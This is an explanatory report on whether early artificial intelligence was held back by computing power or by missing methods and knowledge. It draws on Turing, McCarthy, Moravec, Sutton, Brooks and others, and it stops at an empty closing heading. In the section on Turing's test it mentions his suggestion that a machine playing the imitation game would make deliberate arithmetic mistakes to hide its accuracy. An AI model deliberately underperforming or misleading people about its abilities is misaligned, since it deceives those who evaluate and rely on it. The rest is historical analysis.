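# Compute or algorithms: what held back early artificial intelligence, and what the failed conversation programs show

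## The question, the machines and the test

Artificial intelligence (AI) is the branch of computing that tries to make machines do things that would count as intelligent if a person did them. "Early AI" here means research from about 1950 to 1990, before machine learning on large collections of data became the main approach. Researchers in this period wrote programs that proved theorems, played chess and checked orders for computer equipment, but none that could hold an ordinary conversation, although several founders of the field had expected machines with general intelligence within a generation.

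People disagree about why early artificial intelligence fell short. Some blame the computers, which were slow and had little memory. Others think nobody knew the right procedures to run on them, or that the programs held too few facts about words and the world. These explanations are hard to separate because every failed program combined a particular machine, procedure and set of facts, and the failure alone rarely shows which of them caused it.

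### Early AI in outline

The field takes its name from a summer meeting at Dartmouth College, New Hampshire, in 1956. In *A Proposal for the Dartmouth Summer Research Project on Artificial Intelligence*, McCarthy, Minsky and colleagues (1955) proposed a two-month study by ten men. They started from the conjecture that people could describe every feature of intelligence precisely enough for a machine to simulate it, and they expected to make a significant advance in language, abstraction, problem-solving or self-improvement in one summer. The dispute over compute and algorithms predates the meeting, since the proposal 
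already described limited machine capacity as a smaller obstacle than the inability to write good programs.

Whether AI began at the Dartmouth conference is debatable, and John McCarthy, one of the organisers, discusses the question in *The Dartmouth Conference* (1987). Allen Newell and Herbert Simon, at the Carnegie Institute of Technology, already had the first AI program, the Logic Theorist, which proved theorems in logic. Skinner (2012), in *Building the Second Mind, 1961-1980*, dates its first run to the end of 1955, when graduate students carried it out without a computer, using cards for the data.

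Artificial intelligence research began to receive substantial funding in the 1960s, mostly from the Advanced Research Projects Agency (ARPA, later DARPA) of the US Defense Department. Researchers wrote programs to solve calculus problems and puzzles in small artificial "toy" domains. A group at Stanford built Dendral, which analysed readings from mass spectrometers, the instruments chemists use to identify molecules. Skinner counts it as the field's first significant success on a difficult scientific problem.

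How far the field fell short depends on which forecasts it is judged against. Simon said in 1957 that machines would "in a visible future" handle the same range of problems as human minds, and Marvin Minsky, another Dartmouth organiser, wrote in 1967 that the problem of creating artificial intelligence would be substantially solved within a generation. But Muehlhauser (2016), in *What Should We Learn from Past AI Forecasts?*, checked the original sources and found that some accounts of this early optimism were exaggerated. The most quoted prediction, a machine with average human intelligence in three to eight years, comes from a 1970 article in *Life* magazine, and Minsky denied having said it. The disappointment was real, but many in the profession had not expected quick success. In a 1972 survey of 67 British and American computer scientists working in or near the field, 27 per cent expected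 adult human-level intelligence within 20 years, 32 per cent in 20 to 50 years, and 42 per cent later than that.

Governments cut AI funding in the 1970s, though historians date the cuts differently. The US government had already stopped funding machine translation after an advisory committee reported in 1966 that no machine could yet translate general scientific text. Around 1973 DARPA reduced its AI spending, and in Britain the mathematician James Lighthill wrote a report that led the government to end support at all but two universities. Many histories call this the first "AI winter". Muehlhauser notes that Nils Nilsson, himself an AI researcher, instead describes roughly 1975 to 1985 as boom years. Danny Hillis, who arrived at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) as a student in 1974, remembered explosive growth, then a change of mood within a few years because techniques that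 had worked in demonstrations did not seem to work on larger problems. Each side in the dispute has to explain this pattern.

Part of the field then narrowed its aims and built expert systems, programs that apply specialists' knowledge, typically typed in as if-then rules, to one kind of decision. By 1986 an expert system called R1 was saving the Digital Equipment Corporation (DEC) an estimated 40 million dollars a year by helping it configure customers' orders. The chemical company DuPont had 100 expert systems in use and 500 in development. In 1981 Japan announced its "Fifth Generation" project, a ten-year plan to build intelligent computers. Around 1990 companies and governments pulled back from AI for a second time.

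### Compute, method and knowledge

Most of the argument depends on three terms. *Compute* is the calculating speed, running time and memory available to a program or research project. *Method*, which here means the same as "algorithm", is the procedure a program follows, including how it learns, if it does. *Knowledge* is the facts, word meanings and examples a program holds, whether people typed them in or the program learned them from data. In a program that answers questions about trains, the timetable is knowledge, the steps that turn a typed question into a lookup are method, and the computer running the program supplies the compute. Knowledge and compute overlap a little, because knowledge takes up memory.

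*Run-time compute* is the computation a finished program uses to produce an answer. *Development compute* is the computation its makers use to find, test and train it beforehand. The two can differ greatly. Suppose a good program would run on a small machine, but its makers can find it only by trying 10,000 variants, each of which takes an hour to test. On one such machine, the search would take more than a year. On a machine a thousand times faster, it would take ten hours. Someone who looked only at the finished program would wrongly conclude that hardware had never held its makers back.

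A *binding constraint* is the input whose increase, with the others held fixed, would have improved the result. Whether there is exactly one depends on how the inputs combine. Put compute at 2 and method at 10, in arbitrary units, and suppose that the quality of the result equals the smaller of the two:

$$Q = \min(C, M) = \min(2, 10) = 2$$

Doubling method from 10 to 20 changes nothing, while doubling compute from 2 to 4 doubles the result. Compute is therefore the limit for now, but once it passes 10, method becomes the limit. Two historians could therefore both be right if one said that machines held the field back in 1960 and the other that ideas held it back in 1985.

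Now suppose that quality is the product:

$$Q = C \times M = 2 \times 10 = 20$$

Doubling either input gives 40, so both are constraints and there is no single answer to which one was "the" constraint. Which would have been cheaper to double is a separate question about prices and how discoveries happen, and answering it need not show who was right on the original point. The same reasoning applies if knowledge is added as a third input.

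We can't tell directly which formula describes a real program, so the evidence has to come from how it failed. A program that lacks only speed gives the right answer late, whereas one that lacks the right method gives a wrong answer even when it finishes on time. If speed had been the only limit, early AI should therefore have left behind programs that conversed properly but took hours or days over each reply. We can call this the *slow-program argument*.

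The argument is good but has two weaknesses, the first of which concerns memory. Without enough memory, a program usually stops rather than finishing late, or its makers leave things out so that it fits, and what they leave out can make it look stupid. Alan Turing, the British mathematician whose test is discussed below, remarked that complaining about a machine's lack of diverse behaviour is just complaining about its small storage.

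The other weak place is the *combinatorial explosion*, the exponential growth in the number of possibilities a search must examine as a problem gets larger. With ten options at each step, a search six steps deep has a million sequences to examine, which takes one second at a million sequences a second. At the same speed, twelve steps take more than eleven days and twenty steps take about three million years. The programmer therefore cuts the search short, and the program quickly prints a poor answer. A lack of speed can then look like a lack of method. Speed may not be the real problem, however, since a machine a thousand times faster can search only three steps deeper in the same time, and a procedure that ignored nine options in ten would shorten the search far more. McCarthy and colleagues had already noted in the Dartmouth proposal that one can solve any well-defined problem by trying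 all possible answers in order, and dismissed this method as inefficient.

### The machines

This report uses two units of measurement. MIPS, or millions of instructions per second, is a rough gauge of a computer's speed, because one machine's instruction may do more work than another's and because manufacturers tended to choose flattering averages. A FLOP is one arithmetic operation on floating-point numbers, the form in which computers store decimal numbers. Researchers use FLOPs to measure the computation used to train modern systems. Unlike MIPS, which is a rate, a FLOP count is a total that grows for as long as the machine runs.

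| Machine | Date | Speed | Main memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| IBM 704 | 1954 | 0.04 MIPS | 4,096 words at first, later 32,768 (about 147 kilobytes) |
| PDP-10, first processor (KA10) | late 1960s | 0.38 MIPS | up to 262,144 words (about 1.2 megabytes) |
| PDP-10, third processor (KL10) | 1975 | 1.8 MIPS | the same limit for a single program, at first |
| Workstation with a Motorola 68020 chip | about 1985 | roughly the KL10's | typically a few megabytes |

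The IBM 704 was a vacuum-tube machine. *IBM 704*, a page on a computer chess website, gives its speed as about 40,000 instructions a second and says that Lisp, for decades the favourite language of AI research, was first developed on it. According to computer-history.info's *The IBM 704 and 709 Systems*, its memory grew from 4K to 8K and then 32K words (K means 1,024), each of 36 bits, or binary digits.

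DEC's PDP-10 was the standard machine of the American AI laboratories in the 1970s. The speeds in the table come from DEC's *TOPS 10 20 Sales Training Student Guide*, which was written to help sell the machines, so they are unlikely to be too low. The PDP-10 identified each word of memory by an 18-bit number, so a program could refer to at most 2¹⁸, or 262,144, words. At 36 bits a word, that is 9.4 million bits, or about 1.2 megabytes. Later models could hold more memory in total, but a single program could not use more than this until DEC redesigned the addressing. Many customers had less. The January 1975 Datapro report on the range listed one model with anything from 64K to 256K words.

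Programs also usually had to share the machine. The AI laboratories pioneered timesharing, in which many people use one computer at once from terminals, and at busy hours each user got only a fraction of its rated speed. In a reader's comment under *Relative performance of computers from the 1950s 60s 70s* (2023), a former employee of the group behind Macsyma, MIT's program for algebra, recalls having a whole KL10 to himself on nights, weekends and holidays. He adds that the 68020 workstations of about 1985 were back at the KL10's level, and that in the decade between the two, machines got cheaper rather than faster. One user's memory is weak evidence, but it agrees with the better-known claim by the roboticist Hans Moravec that the power available to individual AI programs barely changed from 1 MIPS between 1960 and 1990.

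A KL10 could do about a million floating-point operations (FLOP) a second on a suitable problem. It would have completed about 3 × 10¹³ FLOP running nonstop for a year.

### Turing's test

Conversation became the measure of success largely because of Turing's *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950), which came out before the field had a name. Turing thought the question "Can machines think?" was too vague to discuss and replaced it with a game. In its first version, a man (A) and a woman (B) sit in one room, and an interrogator, who knows them only as X and Y, sits in another. The interrogator questions them both and must say which is the man. A tries to mislead the interrogator, B tries to help, and everyone communicates in typed text so that their voices don't reveal the answer. Turing then asked what happens when a machine takes A's part.

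Later in the paper Turing gave B's part to a man. Readers have mostly settled on a simpler form, set out in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Turing Test* (2003), in which a judge has to tell one person from one machine. The judge knows from the start that one of the two is a machine, so the machine's task is much harder than fooling someone who suspects nothing.

Typed conversation suited Turing because it let the judge raise almost any subject while ignoring looks and physical skill. The machine may bluff. In one of his sample exchanges, the judge asks for the sum of 34957 and 70764 and, after about 30 seconds, gets the answer 105621. The correct sum is 105721. Turing did not comment on the error there, but he wrote later in the paper that a machine playing the game would make deliberate arithmetic mistakes, since perfect accuracy would give it away.

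Turing predicted that in about fifty years, around 2000, people would be able to program computers with a storage capacity of about 10⁹ so well that an average interrogator would have no more than a 70 per cent chance of identifying the players correctly after five minutes of questioning. Later writers often shorten this to "fooling 30 per cent of judges", which is close enough as long as readers remember that a judge who tossed a coin would be wrong half the time. Turing did not call this figure a pass mark. He also gave no number of trials, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that a fair test would need a good many. With only ten conversations, a program that judges can spot nine times in ten still has about a 7 per cent chance of meeting the 70 per cent standard by luck.

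Turing's storage figure of 10⁹ binary digits equals 125 megabytes, roughly a hundred times what a PDP-10 program could address. By that comparison, no laboratory in the 1970s had the computer he had in mind. But he offered the figure as a generous allowance, saying that he would be surprised if satisfactory play needed more, and he thought the problem was mainly one of programming. He also included magnetic storage when he added up the capacity of the Manchester computer of his day. Nearly all of its storage, about 174,000 binary digits, was on magnetic tracks rather than in the fast electronic store. If slow magnetic storage counts, the large disk drives of the 1970s already held more than 10⁹ binary digits.

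By 2000 no program had come near the forecast. Under the rules, slowness alone could explain a failure, because a machine that needed an hour for every reply would lose a five-minute game however well it answered. But anyone who read the transcript afterwards could see whether the answers were good.

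## The case that the machines were too weak

Hans Moravec made the fullest case that early AI lacked computing power, and he began making it while the shortage lasted. In the early 1970s he was a graduate student at Stanford, writing programs that judged distances by comparing pictures of a scene taken from different positions. Moravec (2004) recalled in *Robot Predictions Evolution* that the laboratory's PDP-10 was far too slow to do even this in real time. His adviser, John McCarthy, thought existing computers were good enough and that progress depended on theoretical breakthroughs.

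### The 1976 estimate

Moravec (1976), in *The Role of Raw Power in Intelligence*, tried to measure the shortage of computing power by comparing the PDP-10 with human vision. Physiologists had worked out roughly what the nerve cells at the back of the eye do. They carry out simple operations on small patches of the image, such as detecting an edge or a movement. Programmers had written similar operations for computers, so Moravec could estimate how much computation the same task took in the eye and in the machine.

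The optic nerve has about a million fibres, so he treated its signal as a picture of a million pixels. The visual cortex is about a thousand times as thick as the layer of cells that performs one simple operation. He assumed that the cortex computes as intensively as the retina, and so estimated that it performs a thousand operations on each picture. The eye takes in about ten pictures a second, so human vision would perform about 10,000 operations a second, each on a whole million-pixel picture.

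For the computer he took one such operation, which subtracts from each pixel the average brightness around it. On a picture of 256 by 256 pixels, a sixteenth of a million, tightly written code needed at least 10 seconds on a PDP-10 with the KA10 processor. A million-pixel picture would have taken 160 seconds. In that time human vision would have completed

$$160 \times 10{,}000 = 1{,}600{,}000$$

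operations to the machine's one. Moravec then reduced the figure. A programmer would not need to apply every operation to every part of every picture, so he allowed the computer a factor of ten and rounded the shortfall down to 100,000.

His other assumptions also favored the PDP-10. He assumed that nobody else was using it, and he set aside the question of whether the picture would fit in memory. At eight bits a pixel, a million-pixel picture fills all the memory that a PDP-10 program could address, leaving no room for the program itself. He also assumed hand-written machine code. He thought the job would need 10 to 100 times as many PDP-10s if the program were in interpreted Lisp, which is easier to write but slower to run.

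Moravec reached a similar figure by counting bits. He took the brain to have 40 billion neurons, each either firing or not and able to switch a thousand times a second, which comes to 40 trillion bits a second. For a KA10, he counted the bits needed to select instructions and memory locations, which came to at most 27 million a second, about 1.5 million times less. This is much weaker evidence than the vision estimate because it counts changes of state whether or not they do useful work. Moravec later rejected measuring computation by counting neural switching.

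Moravec estimated that timesharing left each user with about a tenth of the PDP-10's power, that a high-level language cut this by another factor of ten, and that an interpreter could reduce it tenfold again. An AI program in interpreted Lisp might therefore get a thousandth of the machine's power.

A bigger budget would have narrowed the gap but not closed it. In *Today's Computers, Intelligent Machines and Our Future* (1976, revised 1978), Moravec estimated that the largest scientific computers were about 100 times as fast as a KA10. They sold for around 10 million dollars, compared with half a million for a new KA10 system. He also estimated that AI's machines were between 100,000 and a million times too slow for the things people are specially wired to do. By these estimates, even the best computer in the world would have been 1,000 to 10,000 times too slow.

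### From the retina to the whole brain

More than twenty years later, Moravec (1998), in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, extended the comparison to the whole brain. He now started from the retina alone, which checks about a million places in the image for an edge or a movement, ten times a second. Robot vision programs needed about 100 instructions for each check, so matching the retina takes

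$$10^6 \times 10 \times 100 = 10^9 \text{ instructions a second} = 1{,}000 \text{ MIPS}$$

The brain has a volume of about 1,500 cubic centimetres, which he gave as 100,000 times that of the retina. If the rest of the brain does as much computing for its size, matching it takes

$$1{,}000 \times 100{,}000 = 100{,}000{,}000 \text{ MIPS}$$

He estimated memory separately, from the brain's roughly 100 trillion synapses, the connections between neurons. At one byte each, they would hold 100 million megabytes. A PDP-10 gave a single program about 1 MIPS and 1.2 megabytes, so the machine fell short of the brain by a factor of nearly 100 million in both speed and memory.

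Moravec checked his estimate of the brain's speed against chess. Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, examined 200 million positions a second. An ordinary computer needed about 16,000 instructions to examine each position, so Deep Blue's special chips matched an ordinary computer running at about 3 million MIPS, a thirtieth of that estimate. Moravec found it plausible that Kasparov could apply a thirtieth of his brainpower to chess. But the paper gives no independent measurement of that fraction. If Deep Blue had won with a tenth of the power, it would have been just as plausible that Kasparov used a three-hundredth.

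Multiplying up from the retina is the most doubtful step. Anders Sandberg objected to it in *Peer Commentary on Moravec's Paper* (1998), a set of exchanges between Moravec and his readers, because the retina is flat, highly optimised and very regular, whereas the cortex is a dense three-dimensional network that might do far more computing in the same space. Sandberg also thought Moravec should have compared numbers of neurons. The brain has 1,000 to 10,000 times as many as the retina, which would bring the total down to between 1 million and 10 million MIPS. Sandberg wrote that Moravec's figure might be too small, but by his own ratio it is too large. His separate estimate, based on the signals passing between columns of cells in the cortex, was 10 billion MIPS.

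Moravec answered that volume is a better guide than the number of neurons. Two small neurons use about as much material and energy as one neuron twice the size, so he expected evolution to maximize the computing done per unit of volume. He accepted that the retina is unusual, but he didn't know in which direction this would skew the result. Because vision matters so much, the retina may have evolved to do more computing for its volume than other tissue. But the retina also has to be thin and transparent, and the rest of the brain may do more computing for its volume without that restriction.

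Moravec had counted neurons himself in the 1980s and got 10 trillion operations a second, or 10 million MIPS. His estimate rose tenfold when he switched to volume. Sandberg's lowest and highest figures differ by a factor of 10,000, which is about thirteen years of progress if computers double in speed every year. That is a serious uncertainty for a forecast, but it makes little difference when judging early AI, because even by the lowest figure a 1-MIPS computer is a million times slower than the brain.

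### Thirty years at 1 MIPS

Computer power in general grew about 100,000-fold between 1960 and 1990, by Moravec's figures, but AI didn't improve as computers did. If AI programs had run on computers that much faster and still disappointed, speed could hardly have been the main limit. Moravec argued that they had not run on such computers, because as computers became cheaper, the field spent the savings on more machines instead of faster ones.

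His 1998 paper gives most of the history in this table. The price of the PDP-10 comes from the 1978 version of his essay.

| Period | Typical machine in AI research | Approximate price | Speed, according to Moravec |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late 1950s | IBM 704 | comparable to a supercomputer of 1998 | a good fraction of 1 MIPS |
| 1960s | PDP-1, PDP-6 | a few million dollars | a good fraction of 1 MIPS |
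| 1970s | PDP-10 | half a million dollars | just under 1 MIPS |
| Early 1980s | VAX | 100,000 dollars | 1 MIPS |
| Mid-1980s | Sun-3 workstation | 10,000 dollars | 1 MIPS |
| 1990 | low-end personal computer | 1,000 dollars | 1 MIPS |

Moravec gave a different reason for each decade. In the late 1950s the few AI centres had the largest computers available. Their first results were unimpressive, but after the Soviet Union launched Sputnik in 1957 the US government kept funding AI as a precaution, with enough money to buy medium-sized machines. Military research funding shrank as the Vietnam War ended, and laboratories spent the 1970s on ageing PDP-10s. Stanford's faster KL10 was a gift from the manufacturer. Funding recovered somewhat in the early 1980s, but more research groups shared it. After 1990, when a 1-MIPS machine had become about as cheap as a computer could get, the power available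 to each program began doubling every year. It reached 30 MIPS by 1994 and 500 by 1998.

The line was not as flat as Moravec drew it. By the speeds given earlier, the IBM 704 fell well short of "a good fraction" of 1 MIPS, and the KL10 of 1975 was 45 times as fast. A researcher who moved from a tenth of a shared PDP-10 to his own workstation also gained a good deal of computing power, even if the two machines had the same rating. But these gains are small compared with a factor of 100,000.

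The economist Robin Hanson asked whose computer mattered to the argument. If progress depends on the typical researcher's computer, a government could speed up AI by dismissing most of the field and giving supercomputers to the rest, an idea that Moravec later explored with a small model. If it depends on the best computer any AI researcher had, Moravec needed to show what that was, and Hanson pointed out that Moravec's paper did not. Moravec replied that the field had never been able to afford a supercomputer. Most supercomputers were used to design nuclear weapons or break codes. He added, as a lesser reason, that McCarthy and others had taught generations of students that they didn't need one.

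Computer chess was the most visible exception. According to *AI's Sudden Boil*, a caption to Moravec's chart of AI computing power, the game's prestige led large computer companies to lend their most powerful machines.

During the standstill, nobody ran most AI programs on much faster machines, so their failure up to 1990 is not evidence that speed didn't matter. For the same reason, we don't know from this period what the same programs would have done with 1,000 MIPS, and some might have given the same wrong answers faster.

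### Enough power to fly

Moravec compared artificial intelligence with aviation to argue that more power would have helped. Birds, bats and insects had shown that flight was possible long before anyone built an aeroplane. A flying machine with too little power for its weight, such as Samuel Langley's steam-driven aircraft, was "heartbreakingly difficult" to get right. But "with enough power anything will fly," he wrote, and the builders of even a clumsy design could then learn aerodynamics by improving it.

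Moravec compared AI researchers to people trying to design perfect aeroplanes from first principles. He claimed that brute-force solutions to most AI problems were already known but took too long to run, so researchers spent years looking for faster methods without any evidence that these existed. With more powerful machines, he argued, they could have tried several inefficient methods, seen which worked and refined those. His argument concerned what this report calls development compute at least as much as run-time compute. He thought methods mattered, and he expected the extra power to help researchers find better ones.

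This describes chess well, because a program can in principle try every sequence of moves and the rules determine who has won. It is harder to apply to conversation. Given enough time, a computer could generate every possible reply of 20 words, but it would still need a way to tell which were sensible. Trying every answer works for a well-defined problem, but nobody in 1976 could define a good reply precisely enough for a program to recognise one. It therefore isn't clear what kind of conversation program would have corresponded to the clumsy but powerful aeroplane.

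Moravec also tried to explain why so few colleagues agreed with him. Many people had suspected early on that their machines were too small, but they hoped that clever mathematics and better technology would soon make up the difference. When this didn't happen, he wrote, they fell into wishful thinking, felt that nothing could be done, and worried that admitting the problem would make AI look impractical and lose it funding. He also accused leading researchers of snobbery, saying they wanted AI to resemble theoretical physics, with a few deep laws to discover, and looked down on the idea that it was mostly large-scale engineering. He offered no evidence for these motives beyond having been there, and they don't bear on whether the machines were too weak.

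### Seeing, reasoning and typed conversation

Moravec's case was always strongest for vision, and his own robot shows why. The Stanford cart was a remote-controlled vehicle with a television camera, and a computer steered it around obstacles using only the camera's pictures. In *Rover Visual Obstacle Avoidance*, Moravec called the system "reliable for short runs, but slow". It moved one metre every ten to fifteen minutes, stopping each time to take and process more pictures. The cart is the kind of example the slow-program argument needs, because its program mostly gave the right answer but gave it late.

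The cart also shows how slowness can cause errors. Moravec (1980), in *Obstacle Avoidance and Navigation in the Real World*, described an outdoor run in which the cart avoided two obstacles and hit a third. He blamed the harsh lighting and the shadows, which moved while the cart made its slow progress. A faster computer would have finished before the shadows had moved far. So a wrong answer does not always mean the method is wrong, at least when a program's surroundings change while it runs.

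In *Ripples and Puddles*, Moravec (2000) separated seeing from reasoning more sharply than he had before. Some AI researchers held that the hardware was sufficient and only difficult conceptual problems remained. He thought this could seem plausible for reasoning but was "preposterous for sensing". Eyes and ears take in megabytes of data every second. A program has to weigh thousands or millions of hypotheses to interpret a small piece of it, so a computer too slow to process the data in time cannot see, no matter how good its theory of vision is.

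Moravec's figure of 100 million MIPS is for a program that copies the brain at the level of small groups of neurons, such as those that detect an edge. In the same essay, he conceded that a program that reproduced intelligence more abstractly could need much less computing power, and might even run on existing computers. He thought that finding such a program could take world-class geniuses their whole lives, and he wasn't sure that it existed.

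Typed conversation falls between the two. Because Turing's test uses only text, it leaves out most of the data that eyes and ears would supply. A fast typist produces perhaps ten characters a second, or about ten bytes, which a PDP-10 could easily read. The retina calculation alone therefore cannot show that a conversation program needed a faster machine.

Moravec's case applies to conversation only if ordinary talk draws on the same kind of massive unconscious processing as sight, and he believed it does. In his 1978 essay he listed common-sense reasoning, along with seeing and hearing, among the things that people do most naturally and computers do worst. In the exchange with Hanson he said that Newell, Simon and McCarthy had made a "giant mistake" in thinking they could get full intelligence from the conscious surface of thought. He said that most human intuition is unconscious and needs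 trillions of operations a second as well as terabytes of accumulated knowledge.

The last part of that answer helps his opponents. If a program needs terabytes of knowledge, someone has to supply it, and a faster computer with nothing in its memory would be no better at conversation. Hanson pressed the point, and Moravec agreed that if a few researchers suddenly received enormous computers, "other bottlenecks" would appear. He still thought that computing power determined the pace of progress in practice. Another commentator, Wlodzislaw Duch, pointed out that Japan's Fifth Generation project had advertised how many logical inferences its machines would make each second, but had achieved little. Moravec replied that nobody expects a mouse to converse, though a human brain is only about 1,000 times the size of a mouse's. AI researchers had been working with computers that he estimated were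 100 million times less powerful than a human brain.

The mouse example shows that a system that works as a brain does must be a certain size, but not how much computing power an engineered program needs. A pocket calculator has far less computing power than a mouse, yet it does arithmetic better than people do. The disagreement is over whether conversation is more like arithmetic or sight in the computing power it needs.

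### Sutton's lesson and Brooks's reply

The best-known recent argument for computing power is *The Bitter Lesson* (Sutton, 2019). Rich Sutton, a leading researcher in reinforcement learning, claimed that over 70 years of AI research, general methods that make use of computation have proved the most effective by a large margin. He gave the falling price of computation as the main reason. Researchers tend to plan as if their computers will stay the same, so they build their own knowledge of the problem into the program, which helps at first. Then much faster machines arrive, and a simpler program that can use the extra power overtakes theirs.

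Chess was one of Sutton's examples. Many researchers had tried to give their programs a human understanding of the game, and he wrote that they "were not good losers" when a machine that relied on massive, deep search beat Kasparov.

Moravec's and Sutton's arguments, which are often cited together, are hard to reconcile for the period from 1960 to 1990. Sutton said that massively more computation becomes available in slightly more time than a research project takes. Moravec said that an AI researcher could go through an entire career without getting it. If Moravec was right, researchers who planned for a 1-MIPS machine judged their prospects correctly, and it made sense for them to put human knowledge into their programs. Sutton's lesson also depends on having a method that keeps improving with more computation, so it can't show that computation alone was missing.

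The roboticist Rodney Brooks replied within a week in *A Better Lesson* (2019), arguing that human ingenuity had moved to parts of the work that Sutton wasn't counting. His main example was the convolutional neural network, a program widely used for labelling images. Its designers build in the fact that an object is the same object wherever it appears in the picture. A network that had to learn this would need many times more computation. People also choose each network's structure, decide how to train it, and label the training pictures by hand.

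Brooks thought networks performed worse where their designers had left something out. One network trained for self-driving cars mistook a stop sign with tape on it for a 45-mile-an-hour speed limit sign. People don't make this mistake, because they know stop signs are red and can recognise red in different kinds of light. The network had not learned this from tens of millions of training images.

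Brooks's other objections were about the data, money and power that large networks need. Children can learn from a handful of examples what a network learns from millions. Only very large companies could afford the biggest training runs, and chips were no longer improving at the old rate. A self-driving car's computers used about 2,500 watts, while a brain uses 20. Special-purpose chips would save power but tie the hardware to one kind of network. Brooks concluded that a solution should be judged by everything it requires, including human work.

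The points about cost concern AI's future more than its past, but the convolutional network bears on early AI because it shows that a method can save computation. If building in one fact about images reduces the computation needed for learning by several orders of magnitude, as Brooks claimed, then a laboratory without the idea would need a vastly larger computer to get the same result. Whether that laboratory lacked the idea or the computer would depend on which it could have got more easily. Sutton could answer that a network with this one fact built in still gets most of its knowledge through learning, and that researchers who tried to write all of that knowledge by hand had done worse.

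Samuel Albanie's *Reflections on 2025* (2025) combined Moravec's and Sutton's arguments under the name "the Compute Theory of Everything". Albanie works on testing AI systems and came to the theory through computer vision. He had spent months at Oxford designing specialised networks, and in early 2021 a simpler system beat them because its makers had trained it with far more computation. He strongly emphasises a claim from Moravec's 1998 paper that AI improves at the same pace as researchers get faster hardware. *The compute theory of everything* (2026), on the humanities blog New Savanna, replied that enough computation is necessary but not sufficient.

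Albanie's experience is good evidence that more computation produced better results in 2021, when researchers already had a general learning method and large collections of pictures to feed it. A laboratory in 1970 had neither, so we can't assume that extra computation would have had the same effect there. Albanie also adds to the flight comparison by describing Moravec's opponents as builders of ornithopters, machines that flap their wings. Moravec's own complaint in 1976 was about aircraft with too little power, not aircraft that copied birds too closely.

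### How the forecast fared

Moravec's early forecasts were much too optimistic. In 1976 he priced a machine somewhat weaker than a KA10 at 1,000 dollars, and thought that a million of them would match a human. He expected the price of computing to fall 100-fold in five years and tenfold in the next five, so that a million dollars would buy enough by 1986. By his own later account, the price of 1 MIPS did not fall to 1,000 dollars until 1990. He also raised his estimate of the computing power needed to match a human, from about 1 trillion operations a second in the 1970s to 10 trillion in the 1980s and 100 trillion in the 1990s.

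Moravec's 1998 forecast did better and was about right on speed. He expected 100 million MIPS, or 100 trillion instructions a second, to reach home computers before 2030. Nvidia's GeForce RTX 5090, a graphics card that went on sale in January 2025 for about 2,000 dollars, can perform roughly 100 trillion floating-point operations a second. The comparison is loose, because MIPS describes a general-purpose processor, while a graphics card reaches this speed only when it does the same calculation on many numbers at once. But detecting edges all over a picture is that kind of work.

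He was wrong about memory. He had noticed that computers tended to have about one megabyte for each MIPS, and he expected this to continue. The card has 32 gigabytes, about 1/3,000 of the 100 million megabytes he thought a brain would need.

Having the hardware also did not put a human-level mind in the home. The leading AI systems of 2025 and 2026 run in data centres. Moravec partly foresaw this, since he expected large computers to do the training and then pass the results to many smaller machines. The systems have improved quickly. The research organisation METR measures them by how long a skilled person would need to do the software tasks that they complete half the time. Albanie gives the best result as about 5 minutes in early 2024 and 4 hours 49 minutes in late 2025. In May 2026 METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* put Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview at 16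 hours or more, beyond which METR considers its current tasks unreliable.

But the abilities arrived in a different order from the one Moravec expected. In *Ripples and Puddles* he predicted that perception would come first and that robots would repeat the history of animal minds, matching lizards, then simple mammals, then small primates. Abstract reasoning would come last, in a fourth generation built on the others. Albanie's examples from 2025 are programs trained largely on text, which write and repair software without first learning to move around the physical world.

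## The case that the methods were missing

According to Moravec, the orthodoxy in AI in the early 1970s was that existing computers were good enough. This belief went back to the founders of the field. Some of them thought the machines were already fast enough, while others said only that better programs mattered more.

### What the founders wrote

In 1950 Turing wrote that computers probably did not need to run any faster. Their parts already worked about a thousand times as fast as nerve cells, and he thought this margin would cover any speed a program lost in other ways. The 10⁹ binary digits of storage he allowed for the imitation game were about a hundred times what he considered practicable with existing techniques, but he expected engineers to close that gap.

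Turing's comparison of one machine component with one nerve cell is weak. A component a thousand times as fast as a nerve cell can stand in for a thousand cells by doing each one's work in turn, but the brain has tens of billions of cells working at once. Moravec compared the whole machine with the whole brain, which is largely why he reached the opposite conclusion.

Turing thought harder about the programming. He wrote about a thousand digits of program a day, and he reckoned that sixty people working steadily at that rate might finish the job in fifty years if they threw nothing away. If they worked every day of the year, they would produce

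$$60 \times 1{,}000 \times 365 \times 50 \approx 1.1 \times 10^9$$

digits, almost exactly the storage he had allowed. He wanted a quicker way, and suggested writing a much simpler program that could learn as a child does, and then teaching it.

The 1955 proposal for the Dartmouth meeting was more cautious about the machines. In it, McCarthy and colleagues accepted that computers might be too slow and have too little memory to simulate many of the brain's higher functions, but they thought the major obstacle was "our inability to write programs taking full advantage of what we have". They did not claim that good programs would have been enough on the computers of the time.

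McCarthy (2007) wrote in *What Is Artificial Intelligence?* that, in his opinion, the computers of 30 years earlier were "fast enough if only we knew how to program them". His laboratory was using PDP-10s 30 years earlier, which ran at 1 or 2 MIPS. He acknowledged that other people thought AI needed much faster computers as well as new ideas. According to Moravec, McCarthy used to joke that the missing breakthroughs would take two Newtons and three Einsteins.

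McCarthy's best evidence was the odd mixture of things that computers could and couldn't do. The psychologist Arthur Jensen had suggested that all normal people share the same mental mechanisms and differ only in quantities, which McCarthy took to be speed, short-term memory and the ability to form lasting memories. Computers, by contrast, had plenty of speed and memory but could do only what their designers understood well enough to program. A program might have an ability that children develop in their teens and lack one that two-year-olds have. If computers lacked only speed and memory, we might expect them to manage the easy things first.

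Moravec could explain the same pattern differently. A two-year-old may recognise a toy easily only because a large part of the brain evolved to do that kind of work. If so, we should expect a machine with little computing power to do it badly. The pattern fits both explanations, so it can't show whether early AI lacked computing power or methods.

McCarthy also thought that if people do better than computers at a task, or if computers need a lot of computation to do as well as people, this showed that the programmers did not understand the mental mechanisms involved. But by this rule, no result could count against him, because a program that fails and a program that succeeds by using a huge amount of computation are both taken as signs of a lack of understanding. To support his view, someone would have to find a method that needs less computation.

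McCarthy expected this to happen with the board game Go, which computers still played very badly in 2007. People divide a Go position into parts, then analyse each part and how the parts affect each other, whereas the programs of the time considered the whole board at once. In 2016 DeepMind's AlphaGo beat one of the world's best players. It used a new method, neural networks trained on games, but also far more computation than the programs McCarthy had criticised.

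### McCarthy's reply to Moravec

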